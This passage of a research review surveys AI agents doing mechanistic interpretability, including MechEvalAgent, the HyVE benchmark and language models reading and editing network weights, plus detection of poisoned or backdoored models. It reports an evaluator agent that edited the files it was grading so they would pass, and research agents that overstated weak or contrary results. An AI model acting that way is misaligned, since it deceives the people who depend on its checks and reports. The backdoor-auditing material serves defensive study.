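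Below that level, however, the noise made little difference. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, or the evidence may still have been readable. Suppose the true result gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, and the shuffle moves that value to "store". With α at 0.6, "Mary" gets 0.36 and "store" gets 0.54, so this result alone would be misleading. But if the shuffle picks a different wrong word for each prompt, only the recipient's name gets a high value consistently, and a careful reader could still find the pattern.

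The drop at high noise shows that Claude used the experimental results, but not that it could have reached the same conclusions without having read about the circuit. The agent had instructions to base its conclusions only on those results, so a system that knew the published answer but followed the instructions would also do badly when the results were nonsense. Memory could also help the agent interpret the results, since a faint pattern may be enough to recognise a role it already knows. A better test requires networks whose circuits nobody has published, and other researchers have built benchmarks for this.

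### Swapping heads instead of asking experts

The team also proposed a way to score groups without an answer key. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change what the model predicts. Each head has two sets of weights that can be exchanged separately. The KQ weights (for key and query) determine which tokens the head attends to, and the OV weights (for output and value) determine what it writes when it attends to them.

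For each pair of heads, the team swapped one set at a time on 40 examples and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical probabilities and grows as they differ. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (√JSD_KQ(h₁, h₂) + √JSD_OV(h₁, h₂)).

The groups then get a silhouette score, the same kind of measure that showed *ADAG*'s clusters were poorly separated. For each head, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the grouping's score is the average over all heads. A name mover at an average distance of 0.20 from the other name movers and 0.25 from the nearest other group would score 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. A negative score means a head is closer to another group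 than to its own.

| Average score | Experts | Agent | Single pass | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| Indirect object, Pythia | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Coloured objects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Entity tracking | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.24 |

Both automatic systems did better than chance on every task, so their groups reflect something about how the heads function. The experts did clearly better than either system on three of the five tasks. The agent again had no consistent advantage over the single pass, and the differences between the two were mostly no larger than the spread between repeated runs.

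The systems' best runs look more impressive. On the acronym circuit, each system once scored 0.30, well above the experts' 0.16. But that circuit has only eight heads, so moving a few to different groups can change the score a lot, and the systems had several attempts while the experts had one. Repeated runs are useful in practice because a researcher could keep the highest-scoring grouping without knowing the right answer.

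It is less certain that a higher swap score means a better explanation. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the experts. This is encouraging, but it relies on expert agreement, the standard the team had just questioned. On the Pythia task there was essentially no relationship. Two heads that barely affect the output would also look interchangeable whatever they do, because swapping them changes little. The test ignores the descriptions too, so a system could group the name movers correctly and describe them as verb detectors without lowering its score. The team presents the method as a proof of concept that solves only some of the problems they found.

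### Checking the work by running it

The swap test still scores only the final groups, so it can't tell a careful investigation from a lucky one. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with MechEvalAgent, a system that receives a research project's plan, code, data and report. The system checks whether the conclusions match the recorded results, reruns the code, and tests whether the findings hold for new examples or another model. To test reproducibility, a fresh session receives the plan and code but not the report, so it can't copy the conclusions. A separate agent then compares its results with the originals.

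Bai and colleagues applied MechEvalAgent to 30 interpretability projects. Agents produced 20 of them, half by replicating published work and half by investigating open questions such as how a model detects sarcasm. People wrote the other ten. Three human experts divided the projects among themselves, used the same checklists, and spent an average of 2.2 hours per project. MechEvalAgent agreed with them on more than 80% of the checks. It caught 67 of the 87 failures they found and reported 51 more that they missed. Versions that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreed with the experts far less often.

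In its replication of the indirect-object circuit, the research agent reported that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis. But in the agent's own test, the circuit kept −4.2% of the full model's preference for the right name, which means it slightly preferred the wrong one on average. The original circuit had kept 87%. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent may have remembered the published conclusion. Grading the report against the literature could have rewarded it for reaching the expected answer, but checking it against the agent's own data showed that the answer was unsupported.

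Less dramatic failures also affected the conclusions. In a replication of the acronym study, the agent calculated its main score on only the first 20 examples and didn't say so. The score was 0.66, compared with 0.72 on the full dataset. In a study of how a model handles unanswerable questions, removing the supposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. None of the 20 agent-produced projects passed the check for statistical significance, while 60% of the human-written ones did.

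These figures show that agents often overstate their findings, but the figures are not a precise error rate. MechEvalAgent assessed every project three times, and a check counted as failed if it failed even once. Many of the coding errors were minor, and the research agents had often corrected them a few steps later. The experts also helped write the study, although they made their own assessments before rating MechEvalAgent's.

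Running the code partly solves the process problem, because it shows whether a conclusion follows from the experiments. It doesn't show whether those experiments could have distinguished the right mechanism from a plausible alternative. For the name-mover head, MechEvalAgent could confirm the attention weights and patching effects without noticing that nobody had tried repeating "Mary". The experts found 20 failures that it missed, mostly in interpretation and scope. In one multilingual project, for instance, a +0.13 effect reported for the whole task came from translation alone.

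The evaluator, MechEvalAgent, also needs supervision. It runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and in early tests it sometimes edited the files it was assessing so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues had to restrict its file access and use version control to detect changes. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the same system, Tan (2025) argued that the bottleneck had moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their work.

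## Agents tested on circuits with known answers: HyVE

One way to test an agent on a circuit it is unlikely to have read about is to write a program, turn it into a network and ask the agent how the network works. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, June 2026) introduced AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark of 84 small circuits made this way, and HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), an agent to test on it. The researchers wanted to avoid the problem found in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), where Claude Opus 4.1 could already recall one of the six published circuits.

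### From a program to a network

The programs use RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An operation on each token separately becomes an MLP layer, and an operation that selects positions and averages over them becomes an attention head. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that translates a RASP program directly into a transformer's weights, with no training. Their main example, frac_prevs, calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

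frac_prevs(i) = (1/i) × (is_x(1) + is_x(2) + … + is_x(i)),

where is_x(j) is 1 if token j is "x" and 0 otherwise. For the input "c x a", the outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. In the compiled network, an MLP layer computes is_x for each token, and an attention head in the next layer averages the results.

Compiled networks look very unlike trained ones because most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own reserved space in the network's activity. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new networks to copy the compiled ones, part by part. For example, if the input is "c x a" but the is_x values are replaced with those from "x x a", the compiled network outputs 1, 1 and 2/3. Training pushes the new network to give the same output when the corresponding part receives the same swap. Training also penalises the new network if swapping any part outside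 the circuit changes the output. The resulting network looks much more like an ordinarily trained one. On a measure that is 0 for identical distributions, the difference from an ordinarily trained network's weights was 0.16 for the retrained frac_prevs network and 6.87 for the compiled version.

This doesn't always work. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that the same training was applied to 30 more programs and only the eight networks that passed a check were kept. Even a network that passes may depend on parts outside its official circuit. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the frac_prevs circuit with average activations, almost no outputs stayed within 0.05 of the right value, though 84% stayed within 0.25. They point out that averaging many parts at once can push any network into an abnormal state, so the outside parts may not contribute to the computation.

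Khan and colleagues took 84 of these networks and labelled their 163 components by hand, tracing each one back to a variable in the original program. Every component got a short description and one of five roles:

| Role | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms each position separately | MLP layer | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals | MLP layer | 33 |
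| Indicator | Detects a property of a token | MLP layer | 15 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions | Attention head | 32 |
| Router | Moves content between positions | Attention head | 11 |

In frac_prevs, the MLP layer is an indicator and the attention head is an aggregator. Most circuits are about this simple. The average circuit has 1.94 components, and the largest has ten.

### One circuit through the loop

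HyVE receives a list of the circuit's components and five examples of inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. It studies one component at a time. It first plans an observation, writes and runs Python code for it, and summarises the result. It then proposes a hypothesis about what the component does, designs an intervention to test it, such as activation patching, and predicts the result. After running the test, it decides whether the evidence supports or refutes the hypothesis. Its instructions are to treat unclear results as refutations.

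After a refutation, HyVE proposes a new hypothesis, up to three per component. If none survives, it keeps the last one as a tentative answer. HyVE receives the five roles only after it has examined every component, so they can't shape its hypotheses. It then assigns the roles, writes a one-sentence description of each component, and describes the whole network's task.

HyVE's loop worked well on the MLP layer in frac_prevs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 choosing the experiments, HyVE compared the layer's output on different tokens. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the outputs for other letters, which were 0.04 to 0.07 apart. HyVE proposed that the layer detects "x". To test this, it replaced the layer's output on an "x" with its output on a "c", and then did the reverse. The network's answers changed almost exactly as if the letter had changed (97% and 99% of the full effect). This is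 a strong test because it shows how the layer's output affects the rest of the network, as well as when that output changes.

The attention head was harder. In one description, HyVE correctly stated that the head computes the running fraction of "x" tokens, but wrongly added that it attends more to "x" than to other tokens. In the original program, the head attends equally to all positions so far, and its average gives the right fraction only because the weights are equal. For "c x a", equal weights produce 1/3, but giving "x" twice the weight of each other token would produce 2/4.

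The test HyVE planned could not have caught this mistake. It would have replaced the head's output with its average and checked whether the effect varied with the fraction of "x" tokens. That would show that the head matters, but not how it distributes its attention. Khan and colleagues scored both the description and the plan as partly correct.

The answer key is also slightly uncertain on this point. Gupta and colleagues trained each head to match the program without constraining how it does so internally, so the retrained head may not spread its attention exactly equally. Checking this requires looking at its attention weights.

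### What the scores measure

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct roles | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct whole-task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

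The role scores are less impressive than they look. Always answering "mapper" would score 44% (72 of 163). Answering "mapper" for every MLP layer and "aggregator" for every attention head would score 64% (104 of 163) without any experiments, because HyVE has access to each component's type. Qwen scores barely higher than this second rule, and the best model scores 15 percentage points higher.

The descriptions are a better measure because the agent has to explain what the component does in the particular task. A correct description scores 1, a partly correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each description, and the lower score counted. The judges agreed well with human raters on a sample of 68 descriptions, so the scores are probably reliable. The three stronger models scored close to 0.5, which is what an agent would get if every description were only partly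 correct.

The whole-task scores are the weakest evidence about mechanisms, because HyVE can often work out the task from the examples. Many tasks apply one simple operation to each number, such as squaring it or taking its cosine. HyVE's instructions are to trust the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. It can therefore describe the task correctly even if it has misunderstood every component. Khan and colleagues did not report how well the models do with the examples alone, which would show how much of the 83% depends on looking inside the network.

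### Where the loop breaks

To find out why explanations went wrong, Khan and colleagues examined HyVE's work on 17 components by hand. The hypotheses were rarely the problem. For each of the three stronger models, 16 of the 17 hypotheses followed fully from HyVE's observations, and the other followed in part. Only seven of Qwen's hypotheses followed fully, and Qwen often added details it had no evidence for. A hypothesis that follows from the observations can still be wrong, so HyVE needs a good test.

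The test plans were weaker. On a scale from 0 (the plan doesn't test the hypothesis at all) to 2 (it tests the hypothesis fully), GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71. These numbers are uncertain, because the sample is small and the two human raters agreed only moderately on what makes a good plan. But the examples make the typical fault clear. In one network, an MLP layer detects words that suggest spam, such as "offer" and "free". HyVE guessed that the layer does this by combining information from earlier words, and planned to disrupt the layer and see whether performance fell. Performance would also fall if the layer looked only at the current word, so the test could not check the part of the hypothesis that was wrong.

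GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but only 52% of its code ran without an error, so it often got no usable result from them. Claude's plans were weaker, though 93% of its code ran. Most of the errors were ordinary programming mistakes, such as mixing up the dimensions of arrays, calling library functions incorrectly, or miscounting positions because of the marker that opens every sequence.

HyVE allows up to five attempts at each stage. If each attempt by GPT-5.4 had an independent 48% chance of failing, all five would fail only about 3% of the time (0.48⁵). Yet GPT-5.4 left more components unresolved than Claude or Gemini did, and Khan and colleagues attribute this to failed code. GPT-5.4 therefore probably repeats the same mistakes across attempts. Its stricter plans may also have contributed, because stricter tests refute more wrong hypotheses.

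### What happens without the tests

Khan and colleagues also ran a version of HyVE that skipped the tests and kept its first hypothesis for every component.

| | Correct roles, with → without tests | Component descriptions | Correct whole-task descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% → 70% | 0.46 → 0.45 | 63% → 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% → 73% | 0.58 → 0.51 | 75% → 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% → 69% | 0.59 → 0.53 | 83% → 69% |
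| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% → 68% | 0.25 → 0.24 | 25% → 24% |

Testing helped Claude and Gemini noticeably, but made almost no difference to GPT-5.4 and Qwen. GPT-5.4's descriptions and whole-task scores changed by about as much as they varied between repeated runs on a smaller set of tasks. This fits the earlier diagnosis that GPT-5.4 planned good tests but often couldn't run them, and that Qwen did neither well.

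Even Claude and Gemini get most of their score without any causal evidence. Gemini's untested descriptions score 0.53, about 90% of its score with the full loop. A good score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an agent has tested its explanation, because a model that has seen the activations and five examples can often guess correctly on circuits this simple.

The tests are still necessary, because a researcher who uses HyVE on an unknown network has no answer key and needs to know which explanations to trust. The most relevant figure would be how often hypotheses that passed their tests were right, compared with those HyVE left unresolved. Khan and colleagues give only indirect evidence. The models with fewer unresolved components tended to write better explanations, but there were only four models, and they also differed in other ways.

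An agent without a fixed sequence of steps may not test its explanations. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, using the same model as HyVE (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and the same information, but without HyVE's prescribed steps. Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 others it only observed the network, and in the remaining four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. It described the whole task correctly as often as HyVE did, about 77% of the time, but did worse on roles and component descriptions.

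This result shows that people supplied part of the scientific method. HyVE tests its hypotheses because its designers required a test at that point. The same model could run interventions but often didn't when nothing required it to. A short instruction to test every claim might fix this, though Khan and colleagues did not report trying one with Claude Code.

### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

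Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on Llama-3-8B, a language model that was not built from a program. They used a circuit from Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025). That paper, *All for One*, studied how Llama completes sums such as "42+20+15=" in a single step. To block the exchange of information between tokens in the early layers, Mamidanna and colleagues replaced each token's activity with its average over sums that had the same token in that position but different numbers elsewhere. Llama still answered correctly when they did this for nearly half of its layers. They then found that the final token, after which Llama writes its answer, needs to read the three numbers in only two layers, 15 and 16. With every other route blocked, Llama still correctly answered 99.5% of the sums it had got right before.

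That work established the route but not what each component does. Khan and colleagues chose ten components and used interventions on 99 sums to work out their roles. Head 21 in layer 16, for example, carries the first number to the final token. Silencing it reduced Llama's accuracy from 100% to 19%, and giving it the activation from a sum with a different first number made Llama give the other sum's answer 98% of the time.

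Four of the ten components were deliberate traps. Their outputs pointed towards the correct answer under the logit lens, so they looked important, but removing any one of them left Llama's accuracy at 99% or 100%. An agent that only observed them would probably overestimate their importance.

Three people rated HyVE's descriptions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight of the ten descriptions were correct and two were partly correct. With GPT-5.4, six were correct, three partly correct and one wrong. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, only one was correct and seven were wrong, because Gemini often mistook signals that were related to the answer for causes of it.

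Gemini wrote by far the worst descriptions here, although it had written the best ones on the benchmark by a very small margin. Ten components in one circuit are too few to rank the models, but a gap this large suggests that success on compiled programs may not carry over to ordinary language models.

Claude's work on one component shows what a causal test can add. Three heads carry the third number to the final token. HyVE first guessed that one of them, head 1 in layer 16, was the main carrier, but rejected that hypothesis when silencing the head had no effect on accuracy. It then proposed that the head is a backup that matters only when the other two are missing, and tested this by silencing all three. Accuracy fell significantly further than when only the other two were silenced. In the researchers' own measurements, accuracy was 41% with those two silenced and 12% with all three silenced.

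An agent studying one head at a time could easily miss this kind of role, as with the backup name movers in GPT-2. HyVE also works on one component at a time, but it keeps a record of those it has already explained, which probably helped it consider a backup role. The benchmark gives agents little practice at finding backups, because its networks are trained in a way that discourages parts outside the circuit from taking over. That may be another reason why removing the tests hurt performance so little there.

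Claude probably did not succeed by recalling the answers from its training data. *All for One* appeared after the training cutoffs that the companies report for these models, and it did not contain the individual roles. However, the reference answers come from Khan and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on the original circuit, and no independent team has checked them.

Even ten correct descriptions would not explain how Llama adds. The heads bring the three numbers together, but the reference describes the one MLP that clearly matters, in layer 20, only as building features useful for arithmetic. The researchers found that its output was neither the answer nor the sum of any two of the numbers. What this MLP does with the numbers is still unknown, and HyVE could get a perfect score without finding out.

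### Small circuits that someone else has located

In both the benchmark and the Llama study, HyVE started with a list of the components that mattered. In practice, somebody has to find those components first, and automatic methods still miss some. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares three such methods on 16 of the InterpBench networks. Between 72% and 81% of their errors were real connections they missed, and the rest were false connections they added. An agent that relied on such a method might be explaining an incomplete circuit, and HyVE has no step to detect this.

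The benchmark also doesn't score how well HyVE puts the components together, the step that sceptics consider hardest. HyVE writes a short account of how information flows between the components, but Khan and colleagues grade only the separate components and the final description of the task. The circuits have about two components each, so there is usually little to put together. HyVE also doesn't have to group components, because each has its own role.

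Results on compiled programs may also apply to some networks trained in the normal way. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) reports that small transformers trained on a single algorithmic task often implement readable RASP programs, provided they also work on inputs longer than those in training. Whether language models contain similar programs for parts of what they do is an open question. They also perform a great many tasks with the same weights, while each network in the benchmark performs only one.

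Nobody seems to have published AgenticInterpBench results for models newer than the ones Khan and colleagues tested. Price is not much of an obstacle, since the full benchmark cost $148 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $34 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The closest newer test is *SAEScientist-Bench* (September 2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and eight other models. Agents have to find a feature that matches a given concept, and the benchmark then checks their choice by steering, so it tests the search for single parts, not the explanation of circuits. Stronger coding models would probably make fewer of the programming mistakes that held GPT-5.4 back. It is harder to predict whether they would also design experiments that can distinguish two similar mechanisms, because a badly chosen experiment, unlike code that fails to run, gives no error message.

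## Language models that read and write network weights

HyVE and most other interpretability agents learn about a network by running it on inputs. But the weights determine everything a network computes, so an investigator could in principle discover a mechanism by reading them. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a November 2026 blog post by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do some of this. Weight-space programming is their name for a language model reading or writing another network's weights directly, without training it.

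### What Astra had to work with

In the first experiment, Astra received the weights of four small networks as rows of numbers, with a description of their inputs. Each network had learned to play a simple video game by reinforcement learning (training that adjusts the weights to raise the score). Astra correctly named all four games (Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway) without a list to choose from. In another experiment, a simulated car kept driving into a ramp and stalling. Astra edited 3.5% of the 171,664 weights in the car's controller in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

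The post's title says that language models can "natively" read and write weights, but the eight experiments differed a lot in what else Astra could use:

| Task | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | Weights and labelled inputs | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | Weights | 3 of 3 |
| Repair the car's controller | Weights, one reply | Success in all test runs |
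| Write networks for three games | Rules and source code | Beat networks trained for 100 million steps |
| Find the heads that copy text in small language models | Weights and Python | Exact in 3 of 3 models |
| Pick out the model that flatters users | Weights and Python, then also attention patterns | 0 of 4, then 3 of 3 |
| Write a network that plays Go | Python and up to 50 batches of practice games | Beat a trained network of equal size |
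| Improve a language model at maths | Python and up to 50 forward passes | 7.9% to 48.1% |

A forward pass here means running the network on a batch of practice problems. Matthew Honnibal, one of the post's critics, counts only three experiments that worked from raw weights alone, and says every experiment on a language model used Python. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) adds that most results rest on one to four attempts, with no stated grading rules. Kundu repeated all eight experiments with Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on newly trained networks.

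### Repairing a model that loops

The maths result attracted the most attention. Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the MATH-500 problem set, 93% of its answers hit the token limit, mostly because the model repeated itself. Astra used code and forward passes to trace the loops to one direction that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 write into the model's activity. It subtracted this direction from 64 columns of each MLP's output weights, changing 0.016% of all the weights. The share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33.1%, and the score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

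The edit mainly let Qwen finish its answers, with little sign that it improved Qwen's mathematics. When Kundu reran the unedited model, it finished only 6.7% of its answers, but all of those were correct, so it scored 6.7%. Neither Astra nor Opus could improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops.

Opus cured Qwen's loops in a different place. A language model picks its next token with a probability that depends on the token's raw score z and a setting called temperature, T:

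P(token) ∝ exp(z / T).

Opus multiplied every z by 0.68, which is equivalent to raising the temperature from 0.6 to about 0.88 (0.6/0.68) and also strengthens a penalty on repeated words. Qwen then chooses less likely tokens more often, which breaks the exact repetition. Opus also lowered the scores of "Wait", the word that most loops repeated, and raised the score of the marker that ends the reasoning. Together these changes affected only 6,144 weights and raised the score to 58.1%, compared with 20.9% from the temperature change alone.

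So a large gain shows that an edit works, but not that the editor has found why the model loops. In one run, Opus considered removing an internal direction, as Astra had done. It decided against this because the difference it could measure between looping and finished answers also reflected ordinary reasoning and problem difficulty.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3.5 27B edit its own weights using code and 20 forward passes. They did not allow two easy kinds of edit, those to the output layer and those that only rescale a whole matrix. The model's best edit still raised its accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points. But it withdrew its edit in five of its first eight sessions, and smaller models in the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

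### What the first layer gives away

A team at the Alan Turing Institute in London began checking the MIT results the day after the post appeared. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) showed each of the four game-playing networks to Astra and Opus three times. Both models named the correct game all 12 times. When the team shuffled the weights within each matrix, both did no better than chance, so their earlier answers depended on how the weights were arranged, not only on the size of the network or how well known the games were.

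Most of that information is in the first layer. Each game takes place on a grid of 10 by 10 cells, and every cell has a separate input for each kind of object, such as the player's piece, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. The input is 1 if the object is in that cell and 0 if not. In its simplest form, training changes the weight from input i to unit j by

Δw(i→j) = −η · x(i) · d(j),

where x(i) is the input, d(j) is the error signal at the unit and η is the step size. The paddle in Breakout only moves along the bottom row. For every other cell, the paddle input is always 0, so its weights never change from their small starting values. Training can only change the weights for cells where the paddle appears.

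Anyone can make this visible by calculating the overall size of the 32 weights that leave each input:

size(i) = √(w(i→1)² + w(i→2)² + … + w(i→32)²).

When plotted on the grid, these sizes show a row for Breakout's paddle, a column for Pong's, and the corridors of Pac-Man's maze. The blogger Sean Goedecke produced such maps with a few lines of code, and a person can recognise the games from them. It is still impressive to arrive at the same picture by reading thousands of numbers without tools, but doing so doesn't explain how the network decides what to do.

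Kundu tested networks that offer no such picture. They play Atari games from the console's 128 bytes of memory, where neighbouring inputs have no spatial relationship. Opus named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It found which bytes had the largest weights, then often matched them to memory maps of famous games that it recalled from published sources. For Ms. Pac-Man it also found the important bytes, but it recalled no map that fitted them and named the wrong game all five times.

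### Layout without mechanics

To test how much Astra could read from the weights beyond the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three more games and asked Astra about each one three times. The networks were new, so Astra could not have seen their weights before.

In one game, Whac-A-Mole, moles pop up in nine holes, and the player walks to a mole and whacks it with the action that does nothing in the other games. Astra found all nine holes and named the game every time. But it wrongly inferred that the player collects a mole by stepping on it and that the network avoids the whacking action.

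In the second game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and dodges its bullets. Astra described the movement and the target almost exactly, and identified that "up" has no effect. It never identified the ship as the source of the bullets, and it called the game Frogger in all three runs.

The third game is a shooter in which the player can't leave the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire at targets above and below. In two of the three runs, Astra treated the targets as things to catch. In the other, it reasoned that if the player never changes row, yet "up" and "down" have strong and specialised weights, these actions must do something other than move the player. It concluded with 64% confidence that they fire.

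Some of these questions are harder than they look, because the network's weights don't contain the rules of the game. The weights determine which action the network chooses on a given board, but not what that action does, so no reader could see directly from them that a ship fires bullets. The whacking action is a fairer test, because the weights do determine the network's tendency to choose it when the player stands on a mole, but Astra missed that too.

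### Turning a network back into code

Astra did much better at reading networks that a language model had written. In the Turing replication, it wrote three networks for Breakout from the game's rules and source code, in one reply and without tools. They scored 514, 550 and 307. The MIT team had reported 517, and 25 for their best trained network. That trained network is a weak standard, because other researchers have trained one that scores 679 on this game. Astra did equally well on two unpublished versions of the game, one mirrored and one upside down, so it was not simply recalling a published network.

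The team then gave Claude Opus 5.5 and a separate copy of Astra a Breakout network that Astra had written, and asked them to translate it back into Python. The network averages 503 points over 1,000 games. Both models received the network's weights and the game's rules and source code. They could analyse the weights with code but were instructed not to run the network or simulate the game. Astra finished in about four minutes and Opus in about six. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the team tested.

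The two models also gave the same explanation of how the network works. Two units track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer then moves the paddle towards that column. Nothing in the network responds to the bricks. This explanation is known to be correct because it matches the design Astra described when it wrote the weights.

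A network like this is easier to read than a trained one because it is a program written as weights. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and it uses 6 of the 32 units in the first layer. A trained network of the same shape uses nearly all of its weights, and each weight has a small effect that depends on many others.

The size of the weights also affects how easily a unit can be interpreted. In one of Kundu's experiments, Opus repaired a car controller by adding a unit that computes tanh(1000v), where v is the car's velocity. The output is almost exactly 1 when v is 0.01 and almost exactly −1 when v is −0.01, so a reader can replace the unit with "is the car moving right?" and lose almost nothing. If the weight were 1 instead of 1000, the outputs would be about 0.01 and −0.01, and the unit's meaning would depend on what dozens of other units add to it.

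Other written networks are similar. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) calls the networks that language models wrote for unpublished games "programs in network form". It also examines 21 transformers written for language tasks, in which 99% of the weights are zero and most of the others are small integers or powers of two. These resemble the compiled transformers that HyVE's benchmark descends from.

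The perfect match in 49,189 states is therefore strong evidence that language models can recover a program from weights, but little evidence that they can do so for trained networks, because all the networks that the Turing team decompiled were written by language models. Language models are also much worse at writing weights when there is no obvious program to translate. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged 50% accuracy, whereas comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82% and ordinary training gives 97%.

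### Finding heads by multiplying matrices

The MIT experiment on small language models is closer to ordinary circuit analysis, because those models learned their weights from text. Astra received only the four middle blocks of three models that predict text one character at a time. Without the layers that connect the models' internal numbers to characters, it couldn't run the models on text. It still listed all the attention heads that copy earlier text and no others.

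Such a head, like the one that finds "Sally" after a second "Aunt", usually depends on another head in an earlier layer, which marks each token with the token before it. "Sally" then carries a mark for "Aunt", and the copying head looks for a mark that matches the current token. If two heads cooperate like this, the weights that control where the later head attends must fit what the earlier head writes. Researchers can measure the fit by multiplying the two heads' matrices:

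fit = ‖KQ(later) × OV(earlier)‖ / (‖KQ(later)‖ × ‖OV(earlier)‖).

As in the swap test, KQ determines where a head attends and OV determines what it writes. The norm ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value well above what random matrices give suggests that the later head uses the earlier one's output.

Elhage and colleagues published this kind of analysis in 2021. Astra chose to multiply the matrices without any hint from the MIT team. It may well have read about the method, but it can't have read which heads copy text in these models.

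In Kundu's replication, Opus used the same approach in all 15 runs. Knowing this method helped it find the circuit, and it identified the main copying head every time. Kundu ran the full models, which Opus could not do, to measure how strongly each head copies. In every run, every head Opus named scored higher than every head it left out. But for one model, Opus never found the strongest of the earlier heads, which is in the third layer, because it had concluded that such heads must be in the first.

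This is better evidence of circuit analysis than naming a game, because it identifies how two parts work together. But the task was to search for a mechanism that people had already described, and Astra and Opus both needed code for it.

### Auditing a model from its weights

Takehi and colleagues suggested that language models might one day find hidden problems in a network without running it. Goworek and colleagues tried this with small language models of 190 million weights. They poisoned some so that a secret keyword makes the model write gibberish. They then gave Astra a clean model and a poisoned one as text files, with no code, and asked it to identify the poisoned one.

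Astra chose correctly in 10 of 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training, which a random guesser would manage about once in a thousand tries. It chose correctly in 7 of 10 when the team had added the poison afterwards, and a random guesser would do at least that well about one time in six.

Astra never found the keyword or described the behaviour. In its ten correct answers, it pointed to rare tokens whose weights had changed in the poisoned model but looked untouched in the clean one, and it wrongly identified these tokens as the trigger. They probably came from the gibberish, which the team had drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. So Astra detected a side effect of this attack that a different attack might not produce. A real auditor also often has no clean copy for comparison.

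Harder tests gave weaker results. The team trained adapters (small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour) to give Qwen3.5-0.8B different personalities. In 23 of 32 cases, Astra distinguished a harmless adapter from one that made the model lie or run a scam. When the bad behaviour appeared only after a trigger, Astra did no better than chance.

Access to code and a model's vocabulary seems to help. Kundu trained three pairs of small Gemma models so that one in each pair, the flattering model, repeats whatever answer the user suggests. With code and the vocabulary, Opus identified the flattering model in all six runs by calculating which heads were best at copying answer letters such as "B". But the heads it named from the weights failed Kundu's check, which required them to attend much more to the user's suggestion in the flattering model than in the other. When Opus could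 also see attention patterns, the heads it named passed in all six runs. Kundu notes that the check can't rule out the first set of heads, because Opus chose them for what they copy and the check measures where they attend, and nobody tested them by switching them off.

### Arithmetic, memory or research skill

Critics disagree about what these results show. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) describes how language models read weights without tools as "local arithmetic plus dataset priors", where a prior is an expectation about which dataset a network probably learned from.

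Ahmed gave Opus the weights of small image classifiers. One was trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of photographs in ten classes. Opus identified the dataset and found that four of the ten outputs had similar weights. In the standard order, those four are the vehicles and the other six are animals. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different outputs. Opus found the four similar outputs in their new places, but it still assigned class names by the standard order, so it misinterpreted every pair of classes it tried to interpret.

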